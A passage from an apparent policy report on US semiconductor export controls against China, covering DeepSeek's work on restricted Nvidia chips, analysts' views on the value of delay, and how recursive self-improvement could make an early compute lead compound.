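This is impressive engineering, but working around a limit took up about 15 percent of each chip's units. It is also weak evidence of self-reliance, because the chips were Nvidia's. DeepSeek showed that Chinese developers could do more with restricted American hardware, but it didn't show that they could replace it. American developers can use similar methods on far more chips.

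Even so, Carnegie acknowledges that Chinese developers are producing powerful models and winning market share without easy access to American chips. The gap between models is therefore much smaller than the 50-to-1 gap in chip output. Chinese companies also train on chips they imported earlier or rent abroad, and they use efficient methods to get more out of the chips they have.

### How much a delay is worth

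Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for CSIS, that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner wants to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in US innovation. Blanchette had similar priorities in the March 2023 podcast, where he put domestic resilience first, including training workers for new technologies.

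Whether a temporary delay is worth the drawbacks depends on when the competition matters most. In 2021 Blanchette thought the competition would be largely decided within ten years. Commissioner Derek Scissors asked why the date should be so early when China's worst demographic and financial problems would come in the 2030s. Blanchette replied that they disagreed about when those problems would take effect. In the invented example, China has more compute after ten years than it would have had without controls if its output grows 60 percent a year, but still has less if output grows 30 percent a year.

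The timing matters even more if AI systems can help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group described this as central to the debate over US technology controls in December 2026. If an early lead compounds in this way, China could lose more from a few years of scarce compute than it would later regain from a larger supply of its own chips.
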